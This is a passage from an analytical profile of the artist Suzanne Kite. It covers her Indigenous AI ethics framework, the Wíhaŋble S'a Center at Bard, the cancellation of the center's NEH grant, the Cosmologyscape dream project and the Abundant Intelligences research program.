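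The fourth question is the best. Companies often count a payment as the end of an obligation, and Kite asks what the payment does to the people who receive it. But her list omits one stage of the sweat lodge. People build a lodge only when they need one, and none of the eleven questions is about whether anyone needs the machine. Even when she compares the two, her answer for the computer is circular, since the device exists to house an AI and she doesn't say what the AI is for. The questions also don't cover whether the people at the mine have agreed. The elders could presumably refuse when consulted, but Kite doesn't say what would happen then.

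Refusal comes up in discussions of her work. In *Data Refusal in Conversation with List Projects 31*, a talk at her MIT exhibition, Zong (2025) compared her work with his research on people who decline to give up their data. A twelfth question, about whether to build something at all, would fit easily into her framework.

### Stars, a deer and two owls

Kite's 2021 article in the *American Indian Culture and Research Journal* takes its title from the Lakȟóta elder Stanley Looking Horse's saying that what is on the earth is in the stars and what is in the stars is on the earth. She argues that the correspondence between the constellations and the land around the Black Hills is more than a metaphor. According to the MIT List Visual Arts Center, she contrasts the Lakȟóta, who accept the unknown as the Great Mystery and have long had an ethical way of relating to the stars, with an American fear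 of the unknown. In her view, the American fear produced nuclear weapons, and she expects it to drive the colonization of space.

This is a weak explanation of the bomb, because the United States began its program out of fear that Germany, an enemy it knew fairly well, would build one first. But it helps explain her writing on AI. *Wakȟáŋ*, the word at the head of her 2018 section, is often translated as "sacred", and she defines it there as that which cannot be understood. She asks people to behave well toward things they may never understand, so she has no reason to wait for a theory of machine consciousness.

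In her 2023 essay on postmodernism, Kite describes buying a badly stuffed young deer on eBay for $1,000 and exhibiting it in Tulsa as she found it, to show the horror of its death. A non-Indigenous artist then used the piece to justify an installation with three stuffed birds. Two were long-eared owls, and many Indigenous cultures regard owls as taboo. Kite wrote that she was taking responsibility for the other artist's choice, although she had neither advised it nor approved of it. She also began to consider getting the hides for her own work from Indigenous hunters.

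This is a demanding idea of responsibility, and few software developers would accept it for what strangers do with their code. It is also slow to put into practice. The hide that she and her students scraped at Bard in March 2026 came from a neighbor who hunts with a bow. She hoped to get the next one from hunters of the Stockbridge-Munsee Community, whose ancestors lived in the area. Sourcing a processor this way would take far more arranging, because its materials come from several continents.

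### Kin or instrument

The title of the 2018 essay suggests that Kite regards AI as a relative. In March 2025, however, Tang reported in ArtReview that Kite emphasizes that AI is a "vessel, instrument or other kind of conduit" rather than a collaborator. This is Tang's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of Kite's own view. If it is accurate, Kite seems to have moved away from the view that the essay's title suggests.

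The two positions are closer than they look. Kite treats stones as collaborators and, according to the MIT List Visual Arts Center, made one small stone score in collaboration with the stones themselves. She may well think of the minerals in a computer as kin and of the software as something that passes through them. Being a conduit isn't lowly in her vocabulary, since she called the ceremonial musician Santee Witt "the channel" through which a song arrives. In the 2023 essay, she also quotes the Dakota scholar Kim TallBear on eating bison: "we know that we are eating our relatives". On that understanding, a person may use a relative, even kill one, and still owe it something. "Making Kin with the Machines" (2018) likewise objects to treating AI as a *mere* tool.

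Pechawis goes further than Kite. He imagines AIs that learn Cree and are invited to sacred ceremonies, and he concludes that the machines are kin. In early 2018 he raised the idea at a dinner party with friends from several nations, most of them Native. The majority opposed it, some vehemently. One wrote to him afterwards that they were wary because "AI has been advanced already as exploitative, capitalist technology". Even Goulet agreed only "with a proviso", and thought that many Cree people would refuse outright.

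Kite never addresses that guest's objection directly, but her argument contains an answer. She agrees that the technology is exploitative. But anyone who owns a phone already has a relationship with the mine, and declining to call the phone a relative doesn't end that relationship. This is a good reply to someone who wants to keep using computers without accepting the obligations, but a much weaker one to someone who wants fewer computers, or who suspects that companies would welcome having their products described as family. For that reader, the word "kin" may do harm even if Kite's reasoning is sound.

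### Rogue machines and data centers

Pechawis wrote a passage on superintelligence that readers may easily credit to Kite. He says he fears anonymous machines that work for governments and corporations and act on the values that produced genocide and environmental collapse, not rogue machines that set out to destroy humanity.

Kite's best-known remark on the subject is more optimistic. She told Garcia in 2019 that people who build AI "in a completely good way" needn't worry that "the cyborg monster is going to come murder everyone", because a "hellish world-ending ontology" would no longer lie beneath it. If she means fair mines and good hardware, this is false, because an ethically sourced chip will run a dangerous program as readily as a safe one, and training can give a system aims its makers never intended. If "completely" also covers the data, the software and its governance, the remark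 is closer to true, but mostly by definition, and a developer still couldn't learn from the eleven questions how to check what a trained system will do. Her framework deals much better with the harm people do in making AI than with the harm a finished system might do by itself.

The first kind of harm has since become a subject of public dispute. In Democracy Now!'s *Data Colonialism* (2026), the Oglála Lakȟóta activist Krystal Two Bulls calls the spread of AI data centers onto Indigenous land a modern form of settler colonialism. She lists noise, illness and the loss of water, and says that her people always end up sacrificing their relationship to the land and to "our nonhuman relatives". Her ontology is very close to Kite's, and she concludes from it that people should fight the data centers. But Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organization, reports that some people in Indian Country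 think the centers could benefit tribes.

Kite told Rural Intelligence that three business students were working for her on the environmental impact of AI and data storage, which had proved very hard to calculate. She prefers developing new systems to criticizing existing ones, and supports Indigenous-led AI research that "often does not look like ChatGPT or Claude". She also complained that critics first object to Native people using new technology at all, and then hold them to a higher ethical standard than anyone else.

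The Yawanawa, an Amazonian people who made an AI artwork with the artist Refik Anadol, faced the same criticism in December 2026. In *Why Did an Amazonian Indigenous Group Partner With Refik Anadol*, Di Liscia (2026) asked them how they reconciled the work with the data centers and mining that AI requires. Chief Nixiwaka replied that technology will keep growing even if Indigenous people stay out of it, and asked those who work with it to look at the territories that supply its minerals and water. Mariana Maia, who helped to arrange the project, conceded that its benefits "do not cancel out" AI's effects on the land. Her answer is more candid than the complaint about double standards. That complaint is a fair reply to a charge of hypocrisy, but it does nothing about the damage.

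### Whether a local ethics can travel

Kite holds that an ethics belongs to the place it came from, while the chips and data used in AI come from everywhere. "Making Kin with the Machines," a 2018 essay she wrote with Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista and Archer Pechawis, acknowledges the difficulty. It states that "we do not know if we can scale" such frameworks into general guidelines, but that they had to try. Pechawis noted that Indigenous people make up about 5% of Canada's population and 2% of that of the United States, so even in the best case they would build only a tiny fraction of the world's AI.

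Some Indigenous researchers doubt the project on other grounds. Mongabay (2026) reports that they are skeptical that a broad category of "Indigenous values" exists, and that anyone could translate Indigenous knowledge into AI tools. The first doubt applies to Kite's statement to Rural Intelligence that reciprocity is "the most important Indigenous ethical value". It applies less to her sweat lodge chapter, since she bases it on her own family's teachings and says that she doesn't speak for all Lakȟóta. The second doubt is harder for her to answer. She writes that builders could translate the protocols of the lodge's Fire Keeper into the arrangement of a processor and its memory, but it isn't clear what the translation would preserve apart from an instruction to take care.

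Kite's questions are easier to apply elsewhere than her answers. An engineer in Taiwan can ask who the knowledge keepers are for a given mine without borrowing anything Lakȟóta, and the reply will come from the people who live there. This fits her claim that protocols are local, and it is probably the most her approach can offer a global industry, though the industry remains free not to ask. Lewis has since argued, with Whaanga and Yolgörmez in *Abundant intelligences* (2024), that AI's bias against non-white, non-male and non-Western people comes partly from the narrow theory of knowledge behind it. This argument needs less agreement about ontology, because an engineer can measure at least some of that bias without deciding whether a stone is a relative.

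Kite's advice in Rural Intelligence in 2026 was to go to Indigenous communities and "ask them what kind of AI they want". She said that an ethical computer would have to be right at every level, and that "we're just at the beginning now".

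## The Bard center and the Abundant Intelligences program

Kite is trying to develop such systems at Bard College, where she directs the Wíhaŋble S'a Center for Indigenous AI. Wíhaŋble S'a means "dreamer" in Lakȟóta. She is also Distinguished Artist in Residence and Assistant Professor of American and Indigenous Studies. Bard's announcements give no start dates for these positions, but one from August 28, 2024 lists all three. Assistant professors usually have a doctorate, so she probably joined the faculty after finishing hers in 2023. The same announcement dates her Bard MFA to 2018, so she completed it after moving to Montreal.

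Jason Edward Lewis credits Kite with founding the center. In 2023 she was still forming a group of community members, scientists and students, according to *Indigenous-Led AI*, an article from the Canadian research council SSHRC. One of the group's tasks would be to apply Lakȟóta design principles to wearable AI devices.

### Hides, beadwork and brain recordings

The center occupies several rooms of an old seminary on Bard's Massena Campus, which the college bought in 2023. It holds an open house twice a year. The journalist Jessica Carew Kraft attended the one on March 2, 2026, and wrote the fullest account of the center's work, published in both Chronogram and Rural Intelligence. Her article is admiring and describes a day prepared for guests, so it is better evidence of what the center values than of how it works in an ordinary week.

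Between 35 and 40 people came, most of them Bard students or people connected with the center. Tulah Dillman Stanford, a research assistant, helped them scrape the hair off a deer hide with a two-handled knife. They used the dry method, which is slower than loosening the hair in an alkaline bath first, and the hide was unfinished when everyone went home. Rebecca Yoshino, who directs the college farm, led about 20 visitors to a grove of maples and explained how people tap them for sugar. The research talks followed a meal of lamb stew and included one by Alice Crazy Bull, a Sičáŋǧu Lakȟóta and Shoshone-Paiute art student, on her thesis about Lakȟóta beadwork.

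The organizers were practical about materials. The hide hung over a plastic pipe, and when the firewood cut on campus wouldn't light, they bought some.

On its website, the Wíhaŋble S'a Center calls these practices the root of its approach to ethical AI tools. As in Kite's sweat lodge chapter, students handle a material, learn where it came from and finish by feeding people. This is a plausible way to teach care, but its effect on software is much harder to see. Neither the website nor Kraft describes a design decision that came from the hide work.

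Kite believes that the symbols in Lakȟóta women's quillwork and beadwork form an ancient language that comes from dreams and visions. Her team is testing whether beading puts people in a dreamlike state. They use electroencephalography (EEG) to record the electrical activity of beadworkers' brains through sensors on the scalp, and machine learning to interpret the recordings faster.

The result will depend on what counts as a dream, which for Kite doesn't require sleep. She told Kraft that dreaming could be a flow state, or complete absorption in a task, but that this state comes "from another realm through the body". If absorption is enough, absorbed beadworkers are dreaming by definition and the recordings add little. A more interesting hypothesis would be that their brain activity looks more like a sleeping dreamer's than a knitter's. Researchers could test this by recording EEGs of the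 same people while they bead, knit and dream in their sleep. Kraft doesn't report such a design or any results, and no recording could establish that a symbol came from another realm.

The staff is small and includes many students. Kite works with Kristi Leora Gansworth, whom Kraft describes as a colleague, and with the business students who are trying to calculate AI's environmental impact. The center's community partners are two Native-led arts organizations, Racing Magpie in Rapid City, South Dakota, and Forge Project in Taghkanic, New York. The center's finished work so far is mostly art. The team has turned beadwork symbols into sculptures and musical scores, and student musicians have played the scores at the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art.

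In August 2024, Bard announced a building for the center, public events, a program for fellows and visiting scholars, and research toward ethical frameworks for AI. The center has rooms and holds events, but Kraft doesn't mention any visiting fellows or a completed framework. By then the center had lost the grant that was supposed to help pay for them.

### The federal grant

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US government agency that funds work in fields such as history and philosophy, awarded the center $500,000 in 2024 and designated it a Humanities Research Center on Artificial Intelligence. It was one of five inaugural centers, along with those at North Carolina State University, the University of Oklahoma, the University of Richmond and the University of California, Davis (NEH, 2024). Shelly Lowe, the Navajo scholar who then chaired the agency, had made work with Native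 communities a priority. She left in March 2025 at President Trump's direction.

The NEH canceled more than 1,200 grants at the start of April 2025, and Bard's was one of them. American Historical Association's *NEH Grants* (2026), a government spreadsheet of grants "To Cancel" that became public as a court exhibit, lists the Wíhaŋble S'a Center and marks its grant for termination, with an action date of April 1. The grant was supposed to run from January 2025 to December 2027, and the NEH had paid out none of it. The other four inaugural centers are on the same list, and the agency had paid them nothing either.

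Candice Hopkins, a partner of the center and the director of Forge Project, told the journalist Kalle Benallie later in 2025 that artist-led research centers at Bard had "completely lost all of their federal support". She didn't name the centers, but the Wíhaŋble S'a Center fits her description.

The reason is less certain. A letter to the University of Oklahoma, which OU Daily obtained, states that the NEH was "repurposing its funding allocations" to further the president's agenda. According to the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, searched for grants using keywords that included "indigenous" and "tribal". He also gave ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants and asked whether each related to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion).

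Bard's description, a center "on Indigenous protocols for AI technology", contains one of the keywords. That word can't fully explain the cancellation, because the NEH also canceled the other four centers, whose descriptions don't contain it. The NEH was still willing to fund work on AI. That summer it offered Georgetown University $500,000, plus $250,000 in matching funds, under the same program (NEH, 2025).

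The cancellation ended Oklahoma's plans for three annual conferences on AI and society. Bard's center continued operating, and Kraft writes that it bought its EEG machine with the NEH grant. This is hard to reconcile with a spreadsheet that records no payments. Bard may have bought the machine in the first three months of 2025 and claimed the cost afterwards, or the NEH may have restored some of the money.

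On May 7, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the mass termination of more than 1,400 grants was unlawful and "without legal effect". According to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), she found that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics to choose what to cut. It is unclear from the published record whether Bard has received any money as a result. In March 2026, before the ruling, Rural Intelligence called the center "federally funded" without mentioning the cancellation, and the center's website still presented it as an NEH center, although the payments had apparently stopped.

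### Cosmologyscape

Three months after the cancellation, the center won a $93,000 grant from the Wagner Foundation, a Boston nonprofit. The grant, which Bard College announced on July 1, 2025, was less than a fifth of the federal award. It was for *Cosmologyscape*, an art project that Kite leads with the artist Alisha B. Wormsley, founder of There Are Black People In The Future. Kite had heard Jolene Rickard use the word "cosmologyscape" in 2016. According to CUNY, the project grew out of dreaming workshops that Kite and Wormsley ran for Black and Indigenous participants. They opened it to the public in 2024.

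Anyone can submit a dream. An algorithm translates the dream into symbols from a set of 26, some from Black traditions and some Lakȟóta, and combines them into a quilting pattern. The artists then make objects from the results. By March 2026 these included nine very large silk quilts with beadwork, which took 40 hours to iron. A second machine learning tool turns dreams into designs for benches, so that, in Kite's words, "you can rest on the data". She and Wormsley regard rest and dreaming as acts of liberation.

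The dreamer chooses the symbols in Kite's dream scores, but in *Cosmologyscape* software chooses them for a stranger. Kraft calls the algorithms "culturally informed", which suggests that people who know the symbols had some say in which dreams they are matched with, but neither she nor Bard explains how the matching works. So someone who dreams about a flood can't tell whether the resulting pattern reflects a Lakȟóta reading of water, a Black American one or a statistical association between words. This lack of explanation is awkward for Kite, who values knowing exactly how she trained her own model.

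The project also makes Kite responsible for other people's dreams, and the EEG study adds recordings of their brain activity. She wants to keep both kinds of data on sovereign Indigenous land, under protocols that elders define, instead of on a company's servers. The plan is modeled on the work of Māori researchers in New Zealand, and in March 2026 she still hoped to carry it out in the coming year. It would be a practical way to address the concern about data that other contributors raised in the 2020 position paper, at least for Lakȟóta participants. The plan would be harder to apply to *Cosmologyscape*, because its dreams come from the general public and its symbols from two traditions, so it isn't obvious whose elders should decide.

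Bard announced an exhibition of the project at the Wagner Foundation for January 2026, with tiles of collective dreams along the gallery walls and a "Dream Office" where visitors could rest. According to Kraft's article, a premiere at Carnegie Hall in New York was set for March 11 that year, and PS1, a contemporary art museum in the same city, would show a sculpture in April that students were making at the Bard center. The Vera List Center, whose board Kite now sits on, scheduled a community dinner called "Dream Futures" for October 9 as part of its annual forum. It also listed a tote bag by Kite whose Lakȟóta title means "A Just and Joyful Future".

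### Abundant Intelligences

The center's other main connection is to Abundant Intelligences, an international research program run by Lewis and his colleagues. It aims to design AI from Indigenous knowledge systems, for the benefit of Indigenous communities first. The program has far more money than Kite's center has had. Canada's New Frontiers in Research Fund awarded it 23 million Canadian dollars in 2023, or about 17 million US dollars according to Big Island Now's *$17M grant to improve AI through Indigenous knowledge includes UH teams*. A partnership grant from SSHRC added 2.5 million Canadian dollars. The grants fund the whole program, and Bard hasn't announced what share its center receives.

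The program is meant to last six years, and its original directors were Lewis and Hemi Whaanga of Massey University in New Zealand. Sources differ on the size of the network. In November 2025 Bard College counted 8 universities and 12 Indigenous community organizations, the same figures as in the 2023 announcement. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group lists 48 researchers and collaborators at 13 universities and research institutes, and 8 community organizations. All of them are in Canada, the United States and the Pacific.

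Most of the work takes place in "pods", local groups in which people who hold a community's knowledge work with engineers, scientists and artists. The artist Jackson Two Bears was to lead a Blackfoot and Mohawk pod in Alberta, and Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023) reported plans for another at the University of Hawaiʻi's West Oʻahu campus. Kite's center is the pod at Bard. This structure suits her view that an ethics belongs to a place, but it makes the results harder to combine, because a Lakȟóta rule for handling dream data may be of little use to a Hawaiian group with different obligations.

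Kite helped organize the program's first residency, at the Montalvo Arts Center in California, with Lewis and Scott Benesiinaabandan. Archer Pechawis, her co-author on "Making Kin with the Machines", was among the eight other participants. According to Abundant Intelligences' *Montalvo Residency Report*, one theme was an Indigenous approach to dreams "as coded intelligence". Kite's center now studies a similar subject with beads and an EEG.

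In November 2025, Bard announced that Kite had become a codirector of the whole program for four years. Her specific task is to find more support for its artists' and scholars' own projects. Lewis called her center "one of the six main research nodes" and named Kite as a co-founder of the field of Indigenous AI. He knows the program well, but he isn't a neutral judge of her standing, since he bases the co-founder claim on an essay they wrote together.

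The program has published more about its plans than about working systems. *Making space for Indigenous AI*, an article in the Mohawk community newspaper The Eastern Door, describes the program as "still developing" and reports that its paper in *AI & Society* grew out of the funding application. That paper, by Lewis and colleagues, presents a research agenda, not results. Neither Bard's announcements nor Kraft's article, from 2025 and 2026, mentions a language model, a public dataset or a finished wearable device from Kite's center. The algorithms behind *Cosmologyscape* are the closest thing to a technical product, and nobody has published an evaluation of them.

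This roughly matches the program's schedule. Its researchers planned to concentrate on "Integrations" in the first two years, "Imaginaries" in the next two and "Intelligences" in the fifth and sixth, although work on all three continues throughout. Counting from the 2023 award, the last stage should begin in 2027 and end in 2029. It would be unfair to call the program a failure for not having built new AI by the end of 2026, but the schedule leaves the hardest work until last, with little time to find out whether the systems serve the communities they are for. Kite's term as codirector also ends in late 2029, so she will share the responsibility for delivering the systems.
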